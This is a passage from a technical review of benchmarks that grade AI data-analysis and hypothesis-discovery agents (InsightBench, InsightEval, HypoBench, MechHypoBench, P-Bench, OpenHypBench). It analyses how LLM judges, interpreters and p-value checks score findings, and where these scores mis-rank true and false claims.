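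A formula produces the trend, so Sahu and colleagues could change its size and see when agents stopped noticing it. They took a table whose reference insight is that resolution time increases linearly, varied the slope from −0.1 to 0.9, and ran AgentPoirot with each of the four models. They counted the trend as discovered if the rating was above 0.5.

No model found the rise at slopes below 0.1. Above 0.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo found it every time and Llama-3-70b nearly half the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had particular trouble. At slopes of zero or less there is no rise, so a rating above 0.5 would have suggested that the agent had reported one that wasn't there. No rating was that high, and the paper concludes that the agent produced no false positives.

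That conclusion holds for one claim about one table. AgentPoirot produces 15 findings per table, and the other 14 could all have been false without affecting the rating.

The experiment might also have shown how the judge treats a reversed claim. At a slope of −0.1, an agent could correctly report that resolution times fall, while the reference says they rise. The low ratings could mean that the judge marked such findings down, or that no agent reported a fall. There may have been little fall to report, because at that slope the printed formula reaches zero on day 10 and then goes negative. The program presumably holds the value at some minimum, after which the line is flat.

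### What InsightEval changed

*InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 of InsightBench's entries and found many faults. Some entries had no goal or no table, and some questions were about columns that weren't in the table. One reference insight was that there was too little data on cost-reduction goals, although the table has a category for them. Two insights for the same table contained the same finding, that most hardware incidents involve printers, so a best-match average gives that finding double weight.

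They also found many goals too vague to act on, such as one about "discrepancy and imbalance" in how incidents are distributed. The wording of the goal strongly affects the score. When Sahu and colleagues replaced their specific goals with a request for interesting trends, AgentPoirot's score with GPT-4o fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Switching to the weakest of the four models lowered the score by only half as much.

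To rebuild the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to rewrite each goal and add questions until every table had ten. The model then wrote code to answer the questions and turned the results into insights, and people checked its work at each stage. InsightEval has 1,000 reference insights, so at least 525 are new. A model found the new ones in the tables and reviewers approved them, which is weaker support than knowing the equation that generated the data.

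More specific goals can give away the answer. In one table, a caller named David Loo reports more and more IT incidents. The rewritten goal specifies the two columns to use and includes the instruction to "identify any caller exhibiting a consistent upward trend", so the agent only has to find his name.

The same table's reference insights contradict each other. According to one, Loo raised significantly more incidents than other callers, but according to another, every caller raised 125. An agent would score best by reporting both. For a different table, five of the ten insights compare the workloads of the same two managers, who have 76 and 25 people reporting to them. One of the five describes 76 as 304 percent more than 25. The correct figure is 204 percent, so an agent that does the arithmetic correctly will disagree with the reference.

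These are only two tables, and human reviewers rated InsightEval 93.5 percent correct overall. Zhu and colleagues also report less repetition than in InsightBench, with an average similarity between insights of 0.053, compared with 0.156. But that measure is based on shared words, so it can miss the repetition when five insights state the same fact in different words.

#### Precision and exploration

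InsightEval keeps the best-match average as its recall. For precision, it takes each finding's best rating against any reference insight and averages these over the findings. It combines precision and recall into an F1 score. Each rating is the average of scores from two judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the shop example, the three findings have best ratings of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, so precision is 0.53 and F1 is 0.55. Without the false finding about the north, F1 would be 0.63, so including it now lowers the score. Adding the reversed claim about support calls, rated 0.5, still raises F1, to 0.57, because recall rises and precision falls only slightly. The new measure penalizes off-topic findings, but it penalizes a wrong direction only as much as the judge does. Repeating the best finding also raises precision, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some highly rated findings may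 be duplicates.

Recall and F1 ranked the ten tested systems in the same order, except for one neighboring pair that swapped places. Every system had to submit 12 findings per table, so none could gain by submitting more.

A separate novelty score gives credit for findings that aren't in the reference. A finding rated above 5 out of 10 counts as correct. The rest go to three language models, and a finding counts as novel if at least two accept it. If 6 of 12 findings pass the first test and 2 more pass the second, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. The best system, AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 76.2 percent. The three models receive the goal, a description of the columns and the earlier insights. That is enough to judge whether a claim is plausible, but usually not whether it is true. OpenHypBench instead tests such claims against the equations that generated the data.

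#### Checking the ratings against people

Zhu and colleagues had ten experts score the agents' results on 30 entries. F1 was closer than recall to the experts' scores, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that F1 is the better measure. But F1 was higher than recall for every agent, and the experts' scores were higher than recall too, so adding a constant to every recall score would also have brought recall closer to the experts' scores without making it any better at distinguishing good findings from bad ones.

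Hasegawa and colleagues ran a more informative check on their version of the score. They showed three annotators 50 pairs of findings, each with its reference insight, and asked which finding was closer to the reference and by how much. The difference in the judge's ratings correlated with the annotators' preferences at 0.67, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in those preferences. The references came from government reports, so the check doesn't show how the judge would rate a finding that reverses the direction of a planted effect.

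## HypoBench: multiplying features found by relationships correct

HypoBench's judge checks whether a finding names a feature that really affects the outcome and, if it does, rates how correct the stated relationship is on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Each step has a written description, which leaves less to the judge's discretion than InsightBench's scale from 1 to 10. But false findings don't lower the score, and many of the reference sentences leave out the size of the effect.

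### Outcomes from a regression or a tree

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 194 datasets, most of them synthetic. (This is not the Liu who re-ran DiscoveryBench's biology tasks.) The synthetic topics are voting, personal preferences, college admission, shoe purchases and hours of sunlight at sea, the last borrowed from DiscoveryBench. In the voting and preference tasks, the agent reads tweets instead of a table and must work out for itself which features of the text matter.

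A language model writes phrases and sentence templates for the tweets, and a program combines them. The program then labels each tweet, for example as coming from a Democratic voter, using a logistic regression with random weights:

P(label c) = exp(α<sub>c</sub> + β<sub>c</sub> · z) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(α<sub>k</sub> + β<sub>k</sub> · z)

Here z is a list of ones and zeros showing which phrases the tweet contains, β<sub>c</sub> holds one weight between −5 and 5 for each phrase, and α<sub>c</sub> is a starting value for the label. The tweet gets the label with the highest probability.

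The admission and shoe tasks use a small decision tree, which is a series of questions about the features. One tree might classify students as admitted if they have an A in math and at least one publication, and as rejected otherwise.

Liu and colleagues can make the tasks harder in several ways. The last column below translates each one to the shop.

| Control | Settings | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
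| Features that matter | 1 to 20 | contract type and region also affect leaving |
| Depth of the tree | 1 to 4 | inactivity matters only for monthly customers |
| Noise | 0 to 30 percent of labels flipped | some customers who stayed appear as having left |
| Distractors | 0 to 10 | a column with the customer's favorite color |
| Subtlety | stated or implied | an email mentions "my last order, before Easter" instead of a number of days |

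The college data also come in a counterintuitive version, in which an F in math gets a student admitted. An agent that relies on what it already believes about colleges will get this wrong. DiscoveryBench's planted tasks have no counterintuitive versions to control for prior beliefs.

### The score is a graded recall

The hypothesis discovery rate (HDR) is the share of true features that the agent found, multiplied by the average rating of the relationships it stated for them. If there are n true features and the agent found m of them, then

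HDR = (m / n) × (sum of ratings / m) = sum of ratings / n

The m cancels, so the score is recall with partial credit, in which each true feature contributes its rating and a missed feature contributes zero. Suppose the shop has five true features and an agent finds four, with an average rating of 0.75. Its score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is also its total rating of 3 divided by the five true features. An agent that finds only three but describes all of them perfectly also scores 0.6. DiscoveryBench's Hypothesis Match Score, which inspired this one, multiplies F1 scores, so it does penalize false additions.

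The HDR formula does not count false features. If the first agent also claims that leaving depends on favorite color, star sign and the weather, it still scores 0.6. The main method in the paper, HypoGeniC, keeps a bank of up to 20 hypotheses and replaces those that predict poorly. In the easiest tasks only one feature matters, so 19 of the 20 hypotheses could be false and the score could still be perfect.

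The paper abbreviates the first factor, the feature discovery rate, as FDR. Statisticians use the same letters for the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false, which this score does not measure. That share can differ a lot between methods. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, by Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), data scientists reviewed hypotheses by hand and put the false discovery rate below 5 percent for the paper's own system and at 20 to 25 percent for earlier methods.

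### What earns a middle rating

GPT-4o judges findings using two prompts. The first asks for a yes or no answer on whether the finding and the true hypothesis share an input variable. The judge has to ignore the outcome, so a finding gets no credit for naming it, unlike in DiscoveryBench. The judge also has to ignore direction and thresholds, so "students with high math scores are rejected" matches a true hypothesis that those students are admitted.

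Under the first prompt, an agent's hypothesis matches a true one if the two share a single variable. The shoe task describes each customer by seven attributes, such as age and hat color. A single sentence claiming that all seven affect the choice of shoes would match every true hypothesis, so the agent would get credit for finding every feature without learning anything. Only the second prompt could then lower its score.

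The second prompt has these ratings:

- 1 for a perfect match
- 0.75 for getting the main relationship right but missing minor details
- 0.5 for a partly correct finding that lacks important variables or conditions
- 0.25 for a finding that is barely relevant
- 0 for a finding that is wrong or contradicts the truth

The prompt is clearest about direction, because a clear contradiction must always get 0. A finding about an interaction gets credit in proportion to the conditions it captures. If the truth is that students with an A in math and at least two publications get in, "students with an A in math get in" earns 0.5. The prompt doesn't mention magnitude, so the judge has to decide whether a wrong number is a minor detail.

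One of the worked examples gives a rating of 0.5 to a finding with the correct outcome but the wrong variable. The true hypothesis is that people who watch health-related shows prefer healthy food, and the finding is that people who enjoy hiking do. The judge should reject a pair like this at the first prompt, so the example matters only if the judge mistakenly answers yes there. In that case, the example encourages the judge to give half credit to a finding about the wrong cause.

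Findings A to E all name the days since the last purchase, the only true feature in the example. Each therefore has a feature discovery rate of 1, so its score equals its relationship rating.

| Finding | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: about six points likelier after seven weeks | 1 | matches |
| B: rises steadily | 0.5 or 0.75 | right direction, no threshold |
| C: 15 points after day 47 | 0.75 or 1 | right except for the size |
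| D: falls by six points after day 47 | 0 | contradicts |
| E: is related | 0.25 or 0.5 | no direction |

This is the first of the three rules to reliably put the wrong answers in the manager's order (C, B, E, D), apart from possible ties, because it gives no credit when the direction is wrong and deducts only a step or two for a missing detail. A statistician would object that E scores below C, even though E is true and C is false.

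### What is a correct relationship?

The table assumes that the reference sentence includes the six points, but HypoBench's sentences for the voting and preference tasks would leave them out. For each phrase, a program looks up the labels with the highest and lowest weights and fills in a template. A positive weight becomes "likely" and a negative weight becomes "unlikely". If both weights have the same sign, the program adds "highly" or "a bit". The shop's planted effect would become something like "if the customer has been inactive for over 47 days, then they are likely to leave and unlikely to stay". C agrees with that sentence as well as A does, so both should get 1.

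The sentence is also false, since only 26 percent of those customers leave. If the program gave each customer the more probable label, as it does with the tweets, it would record everyone as staying and the effect would disappear from the data. HypoBench can instead sample the labels from their probabilities, which would preserve the effect.

Using the sign of a weight causes another problem when there are several labels. In this kind of regression, only the differences between weights matter, because adding 3 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a phrase has weights of 4 for Republican, 2 for third party and 1 for Democratic, and the three labels would otherwise be equally likely. Adding the phrase to a tweet cuts the probability of "Democratic" from 33 percent to 4 percent. But because all three weights are positive, the published rule produces a sentence saying that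 the tweet is "a bit likely" to be Democratic. An agent that correctly reports the fall contradicts the reference and could get 0. If the program draws weights uniformly between −5 and 5, all three will have the same sign for about a quarter of the phrases.

With a tree, a feature may not have a single relationship with the outcome. Suppose inactivity makes monthly customers more likely to leave and yearly customers less likely. "Inactive customers leave more" could get 0.5 for capturing part of the rule or 0 for contradicting the rest. Proportional credit also limits the scores of short findings. If an agent reports each of a rule's four conditions in its own sentence, every sentence captures a quarter of the rule, and the average is 0.25 instead of 1. That may be fair, because the agent hasn't noticed that the conditions work together, but it makes the score depend on how the agent divides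 its findings into sentences.

Liu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the marine task, where the true hypothesis is that sunlight hours increase as the water gets clearer, particularly when there are fewer clouds. All four methods found the features. Hypotheses written without any data got a relationship rating of 0.625, while HypoGeniC's got 0.5 even though they predicted sunlight hours slightly better. After reading the hypotheses, the researchers concluded that relationship correctness was "hard to quantify" for this task and that prediction error was the better guide.

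### The 2025 results

The 2025 experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind current models. With HypoGeniC and the easiest settings (one feature, a tree of depth 1, no noise and no distractors), the DeepSeek model had the highest HDR, 93.8 percent. It was also the best at depth 4, with 38.8 percent. The abstract gives 38.8 percent as the result for the hardest tasks, but it comes from increasing depth alone, without raising the other difficulty controls.

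The other scores at depth 1 were 87.5 for Llama, 81.3 for Qwen and 75.0 for GPT-4o-mini. All four scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, as they would be if each were the average of four ratings that move in steps of 0.25. If that is how they arose, each model beat the next by only one step on one rating, so the ranking means very little.

Scores also varied widely by topic. Some models scored 100 percent on the easiest admission and shoe tasks, but the best scores on the easiest voting and preference tasks were 66.7 and 48.3 percent. Models could guess part of the answer without seeing any data, scoring above 50 percent on the easiest admission and shoe tasks and below 20 percent on voting and preferences. In the counterintuitive college data, every model except GPT-4o-mini still recovered the simpler rules, so those models were learning from the data. With more complex rules, the average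 fell below 15 percent.

The averages over all synthetic settings show where the points went. These are for GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Features found | Relationship rating | HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses written without data | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| One prompt with examples | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Repeated revision after errors | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

(The first two columns don't always multiply to the third because each column is an average over many datasets.) Even without data, the model named most of the true features. The relationships were much harder to get right, and HypoGeniC received less than half the available credit for them.

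### What changed in 2026

The February 2026 revision keeps these results but reduces HDR to a diagnostic for the synthetic tasks. The primary measure is now whether a language model can use the hypotheses to predict outcomes for new examples. Liu and colleagues also describe HDR as "recall-oriented", which fits the algebra above.

HypoBench also checked its judge, GPT-4o, by having two people grade 100 pairs of true and generated hypotheses without seeing GPT-4o's grades. The pairs were chosen to cover the different topics and score ranges.

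| Question | Measure | Between the two people | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature? | Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Same feature? | raw agreement | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| Relationship rating | weighted kappa | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Relationship rating | within one step | 97.1% | 78.1% |

Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement. On features, GPT-4o did nearly as well as a second person, although the comparison may overstate its performance. Matching 82 out of 92 pairs would give the figure of 89.1 percent, and the two people agreed on 92 pairs. If the researchers tested GPT-4o only on those pairs, they left out the hardest cases.

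The relationship ratings are less reassuring. About 22 percent of GPT-4o's ratings were at least two steps from the human consensus, which is half the scale, though Liu and colleagues call the agreement substantial. The other 78 percent were within one step, but two graders choosing among the five ratings at random would be that close 52 percent of the time, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In the worked case with five true features, one rating off by two steps changes the score from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7.

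The revision also tests OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than the original four, on 11 of the synthetic datasets. The model received all the training data at once and had to write exactly 20 hypotheses. It found 99 percent of the features, but its average relationship rating and its HDR were both 0.52. On the admission tasks it found every feature at every depth tested, but its relationship rating fell from 1 at depth 2 to 0.45 at depth 3 and 0.25 at depth 4. Under the prompt, stating one condition out of four would also earn a rating of 0.25, though this may be a coincidence. When an agent finds nearly every feature, its HDR nearly equals its relationship rating, the grade on which GPT-4o and the human graders agreed less.

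## Grading what a finding implies instead of how it is worded

DiscoveryBench, InsightBench and HypoBench all have a judge compare one sentence with another. The other approach from the first section checks what a finding implies about particular cases. If D were true, customers at day 60 would leave less often than customers at day 30, but the builder knows they leave more often. A language model may still have to read the finding, but it doesn't have to decide how similar two claims are.

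### Labeling texts with the finding

One version of this grades findings about how two collections of text differ. Each finding is a description, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", that fits one collection more often than the other. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people mark whether a description fit each text in a sample, then subtracted the rate in the second collection from the rate in the first. If 30 percent of patients on drug A mention paranoia and 10 percent on drug B do, the score is 0.2. An agent that names drug B instead gets −0.2. But for their 300 synthetic problems, in which they had planted the difference, they instead asked a language model whether the agent's description was equivalent to the planted one.

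*Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024), by some of the same researchers, used labels to check findings against known answers, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) adopted the method. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, apply it to planted differences. They start from summaries of bills in the US Congress, which people had already sorted by subtopic. To plant a difference, they might put health bills about mental health in collection A and health bills about the drug industry in collection B. The grading has three steps:

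1. A language model, Qwen3-30B, reads each test text and answers yes or no to whether the agent's description fits it.
2. A program correlates these answers with the true subtopics and pairs each finding with one planted difference, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation.
3. For each pair, it computes an F1 that treats the model's yes answers as guesses at which texts belong to the planted subtopic. The score is the average over pairs.

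Suppose the test set has 40 summaries about mental health and 40 about the drug industry, roughly as in the mildest version of the experiment. An agent reports "is about health". This description fits all 80 summaries, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. That score is generous, because both collections contain the same number of health bills and the agent has missed the difference between them.

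The language model answers many small yes-or-no questions, none of which mention the planted answer, so a finding can't score higher by resembling the reference sentence. Occasional mistakes have little effect on the score across hundreds of texts, but consistently misreading a description would still distort it.

Earlier work used GPT-4o-mini for the labeling. Xu and colleagues wanted a model they could run on their own machines, so they compared one with GPT-4o-mini by having both label 20 hypotheses on 30 bills each. The two models agreed on 95.3 percent of the 600 pairs. How far that exceeds chance depends on how often they answered yes. If each said yes half the time, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.91. If each said yes to only 5 percent of pairs, which is plausible for narrow subtopics, they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance and kappa would be about 0.5. Comparing the models with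 each other also can't reveal a mistake that both make.

### When labels and wording disagree

These papers also report a surface similarity, for which a judge reads the two descriptions and calls them the same (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0). Xu and colleagues use GPT-4.1 and average five answers. Some pairs from *Explaining Datasets in Words* show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Reference topic | Agent's description | Surface similarity | F1 from labels |
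|---|---|---|---|
| athlete | sports | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| politics | a political figure | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| film | film | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| artist | music | 0.50 | 0.37 |

"Sports" and "athlete" mean different things, but in this dataset they apply to almost the same texts, so the labels can't distinguish them. "Film" matches exactly in wording but falls 0.09 short of a perfect score, presumably because the labeling model and the dataset differ slightly on which texts count as being about film. Findings that received the judge's middle grade score anywhere from 0.37 to 0.98.

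The measures can also rank methods differently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that, on a set of congressional bills, its own method has an F1 of 0.67 and BERTopic, an older tool that clusters texts by topic, has an F1 of 0.65. But BERTopic scores higher on surface similarity, 0.88 to 0.78.

In the mildest setting of Xu and colleagues' first experiment, one baseline shows GPT-4.1 some texts, marked by topic, and asks for differences. Excluding a reference method that sees the answer, this baseline ranks second of eight by F1 and sixth by surface similarity. It scores 0.410 on F1 against 0.394 for lasso, a standard feature-selection method, and that lead is well within the variation between runs. On surface similarity, lasso leads by much more, 0.557 to 0.330. Part of that gap may come from tuning. Lasso selects from features that another model learns, and Xu and colleagues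 chose that model's settings to maximize surface similarity to the planted answers on validation data. They did not tune the direct prompt this way. Their own best method comes first on both measures in every setting, so the main result doesn't depend on this.

Neither measure checks whether a finding gets the direction of a difference right. In the second experiment, a subtopic is typical of collection A before 2011 and of collection B afterward. A finding that names the subtopic gets full marks even if it mentions neither the collection nor the reversal. The signed difference that Zhong and colleagues used on real text would at least detect a finding that names the wrong collection.

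### Predicting which way the outcome moves

MechHypoBench, the benchmark in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, focuses on direction. Its ground truth comes from mechanisms described in 244 scientific papers, not from effects planted at random. With help from a language model, the researchers turned each paper's claims into a graph with numerical functions. They then took conditions, such as measurement times and groups, from an unrelated real dataset and used the functions to generate the outcomes. Neutral labels replace the original scientific terms so that an agent can't easily recall the paper.

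The agent analyzes the data and writes a hypothesis. The interpreter, the separate model mentioned in the first section, is GPT-5.6 Terra. It receives only that hypothesis and descriptions of paired conditions that differ in one respect, and for each pair it gives probabilities for a fall, no change and a rise. The agent doesn't answer these questions itself because it could draw on results that it never wrote down. A program then computes two scores:

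MCA = share of pairs for which the likeliest direction is the true one

MCNLL = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(true direction)

MCA stands for Mechanism Consequence Agreement, where higher is better. MCNLL is the negative log-likelihood version, where lower is better, and it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. An interpreter that gave each direction a probability of one third would have an MCNLL of ln 3, or about 1.10.

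The table shows how A to E might do on three comparisons, using invented probabilities for the true direction. For E, the interpreter assigns 0.5 to a rise, 0.3 to a fall and 0.2 to no change each time, based on a guess that inactive customers are usually the ones who leave.

| Comparison | Truth | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 to day 60 | rise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
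| Day 10 to day 40 | no change | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Day 60 to day 90 | no change | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| **MCA** | | 100% | 33% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| **MCNLL** | | 0.09 | 2.01 | 0.09 | 1.37 | 1.30 |

The first comparison clearly separates D from A. On that row alone, the wrong answers rank in the manager's order, with C and B tied, then E, then D. Adding the other two rows moves B to the bottom on MCNLL, because B wrongly predicts a rise on both flat stretches and D is right about them. So the ranking depends on how many comparisons cross day 47, which the benchmark builder chooses.

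C gets the same score as A however many comparisons the builder adds, because 15 points and six points are both rises. To catch C, the builder has to ask for an amount. *BoxingGym* (2025) does something like this. One model experiments on a simulated system and writes an explanation, and a second model predicts the system's behavior from the explanation alone. The score is the size of the second model's prediction error. But *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which reused the benchmark, found that this score varied a lot.

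#### Results and controls

The 300 tasks include 120 easy and 180 hard ones. These are some of the results, for agents without extra instructions:

| Hypothesis given to the interpreter | MCA, easy | MCA, hard | MCNLL, easy | MCNLL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 64.6% | 49.3% | 0.93 | 1.39 |
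| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2% | 43.8% | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex | 41.4% | 31.2% | 1.73 | 2.16 |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.94 | 2.00 |

The top row is good evidence that the interpreter can follow a complete description. The second row leaves out the numbers, and on hard tasks the interpreter then gets the direction wrong about one time in six, even though the hypothesis describes the true mechanism. An agent that writes in ordinary sentences therefore can't be expected to reach 100 percent.

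The mismatched hypotheses are more worrying. They don't describe the mechanism behind the task, yet on hard tasks they got more directions right than most of the agents. This is most likely because they predict a rise or a fall, while an interpreter with little information tends to answer "no change", which is rarely true. On MCNLL, though, they have the worst scores in the table. The agents also did poorly on this measure. On hard tasks every agent scored worse than 1.10, so an interpreter that ignored their hypotheses and split its probability evenly would have done better.

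Failed runs account for some of this. The general-purpose agents returned a valid answer on 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks, depending on the setup, and a missing answer gets the "no hypothesis" score. The two measures also rank some agents differently. On hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash does better than Claude Sonnet 5 on MCA but worse on MCNLL.

Ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds rated the clarity of the tasks' comparisons 4.9 out of 5 and the validity of the true directions nearly 5. They did not rate the interpreter's reading of the agents' hypotheses, which is the step left to a language model. That step is hardest when a hypothesis is vague and the model has to fill in missing details. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which uses a similar method to grade explanations of the units inside a neural network, points out that a wrong explanation can score well if the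 model reading it shares the misunderstanding of the model that wrote it.

### Reporting a p-value instead of a sentence

The grader needs no language model if the agent reports numbers. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics course materials. Each task supplies a dataset and a hypothesis, such as that a mutation is associated with cancer that has spread. The agent chooses a statistical test, runs it, and reports a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis of no effect. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Below 0.05, the agent should reject.)

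Raw accuracy checks only the decision. Strict accuracy also requires the p-value to be close to the one in the answer key, after converting both to a z-score:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2), with |z(agent) − z(key)| < 0.5

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The conversion spreads out the small p-values, where most of the useful differences are.

In the first section's table of 1,000 shop customers, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a measured difference in leaving of exactly six points gives a z of 2.2 and a p of 0.026. An agent that reports a p of 0.04 passes both checks. One that reports 0.001 makes the right decision but fails Strict because it is off by 1.1 in z. One that reports 0.06 is off by only 0.35 but fails both checks because it makes the wrong decision.

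GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 percent Raw and 30.5 percent Strict on the hard tasks. A coin flip would score 50 percent on Raw, so the decision alone is weak evidence of whether an agent did the analysis correctly.

#### Answer keys for training

The planted effects are in a separate set of 8,642 synthetic tasks, which Miao and colleagues used to train their own agent, Fisher-R1. A program simulates a dataset with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one, runs the standard test on it and saves the result as the answer key. The key therefore records the test's result rather than the planted effect, and sampling error can make the two disagree. About one in 20 datasets simulated with no effect will still give a p-value below 0.05, and for those the answer in the key is to reject the null hypothesis.

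During training, 90 percent of the reward falls exponentially as the error in the p-value, measured in z, grows. The other 10 percent depends on the decision. The agent above that reported 0.001 would earn 0.9 × e<sup>−1.06</sup> + 0.1, or about 0.41. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter version's Strict score on hard tasks from 13.2 to 30.6 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4's.

Miao and colleagues don't grade the choice of test, because several may be defensible, but the p-value in the answer key comes from one of them. In one synthetic task about server delays, the key's p-value is 0.018, from a rank-based test. A t-test on the same data gives 0.071, so an agent that used it would fail.

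#### What the numbers leave out

P-Bench supplies the hypothesis, so the agent doesn't have to discover anything. The score also ignores most of what a finding normally says. Suppose the question is whether being inactive for more than 47 days is associated with leaving:

- E, with a p-value of 0.026, gets full marks, because "related" is all the question asks.
- D gets full marks too. A two-sided p-value is the same for a rise of six points and a fall of six, so an agent that mixed up the codes for "left" and "stayed" would pass.
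- C probably fails Strict. A difference of 15 points with the same standard error has a z of 5.6.

MechHypoBench passes C and fails D, while P-Bench fails C and passes D. The agent must state the effect and a confidence interval in its final answer, so the sign would be easy to check, but neither Raw nor Strict checks it.

### Right answers from wrong findings

The main objection to grading by implications is that a wrong finding can imply the right answers on whichever cases the builder happened to choose. B is wrong that risk rises steadily, for example, but it correctly predicts that a customer at day 60 is more likely to leave than one at day 30.

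*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scores how well a proposed law fits the data separately from how much of the true law it contains. On the atmospheric carbon dioxide record, GPT-5.5 fit the data better than the reference law but recovered only the trend, which earned a quarter of the credit for structure. On a problem about how light bends, it recovered the whole law but fit the data worse than the reference. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) also records predictive success and recovery of the mechanism separately, so an agent can pass one and fail the other.

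Testing on held-out data doesn't necessarily help, because such data usually come from the same conditions as the original data. *Position* (2026) describes three agents whose measure passed held-out validation while encoding the wrong physics, and argues that such errors appear only when conditions change. It accepts that held-out data are enough for many practical uses. B is adequate for a shop that only compares day 30 with day 60.

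The builder can address this by choosing cases where right and wrong findings imply different answers. Going from day 10 to day 40 is enough to show that B is wrong. MechHypoBench takes a similar approach to sorting its tasks. It runs a simple baseline that uses the overall relationship between each condition and the outcome, and it counts a task as hard if the baseline gets at least six of ten comparisons wrong. An agent can't do well on those tasks by reporting the obvious pattern.

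*Unsatz* (2026) goes further in testing programs that agents submit to simulate a system. Its hidden tests use starting conditions outside the usual range, interventions the agent could not try, and runs several times longer than normal. The score is the average error on the group of tests where the program did worst, so doing well on the easy cases can't make up for failing the others. People who plant effects can write similar tests because they can compute the true outcome under any condition. *Searching for What Matters* does this by intervening on a hidden causal model.

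The builder still has to guess which mistakes agents will make and how much precision to demand. For example, comparing day 30 with day 48 would mark A wrong, because seven weeks is 49 days.

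## OpenHypBench: testing claims by intervening on the hidden model

OpenHypBench (October 2026) also grades a finding by what it implies, but it computes the implication instead of having a language model work it out. The evaluator has the equations that generated the data, so it can set a variable to a chosen value, rerun the equations and measure how the outcome changes. It can also confirm a true finding that the builder never planted. However, a finding with one wrong detail scores nothing. A language model still decides which planted effects the agent has recovered.

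### A table and an outcome

The agent gets a table and the name of one yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. Nobody tells it which columns matter or how many effects to look for.

The 15 tasks cover census data, e-commerce, education, finance and health. Each has 53 to 65 variables and 1 to 10 million rows, while InsightBench's tables have 500 rows. The 15 tasks contain 351 planted effects, about 23 per task. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and Amazon, took the column names and the distribution of values in each column from public datasets, then made up the relationships between columns. Some columns are decoys. A decoy correlates with a real cause because both depend on a third variable, but it has no effect on the outcome.

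Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the planted effects after seeing the column names, the outcome and four examples, but no rows of data. The prompt requested one functional form at a time. There are seven:

| Form | Planted | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone threshold | 30 | Past 47 days without a purchase, leaving rises by six points |
| Non-monotone | 47 | Customers who get very few or very many emails leave more than those in between |
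| Derived feature | 50 | The ratio of returns to orders affects leaving |
| Interaction reversal | 71 | A discount makes new customers stay and old customers leave |
| Subpopulation-specific | 57 | Late deliveries raise leaving, but only among monthly customers |
| Simpson's reversal | 47 | Customers who call support leave less overall, but more within each type of contract |
| Mediation | 49 | The newsletter prompts purchases, and recent purchases reduce leaving |

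As an example of Simpson's reversal, suppose that 12 percent of yearly customers who call support leave, compared with 8 percent of those who don't call. Among monthly customers, the figures are 34 and 30 percent. Callers are four percentage points more likely to leave in both groups. But if 80 percent of callers and 20 percent of non-callers have yearly contracts, then 16.4 percent of callers leave overall, compared with 25.6 percent of non-callers, so an agent that looks only at the totals will get the direction wrong.

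### Forcing a variable to a value

The shop's structural causal model could look like this:

contract = monthly or yearly, with equal probability

days = a random number that tends to be higher for monthly customers

P(leave) = base rate for the contract + 0.06 × [days > 47]

Suppose the base rate is 30 percent for monthly customers and 10 percent for yearly ones, and that 60 percent of monthly and 40 percent of yearly customers are past day 47. In the table, 28 percent of customers past day 47 leave, compared with 18 percent of the rest. Inactivity adds only six points of that ten-point difference. The other four are there because the inactive group contains more monthly customers, who leave more often anyway.

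An intervention removes those four points. The intervention do(days = 60) replaces the second equation with the constant 60 and leaves the others alone. Half the customers are still monthly, and 26 percent leave. Under do(days = 30), 20 percent leave. The evaluator measures the difference between two such runs:

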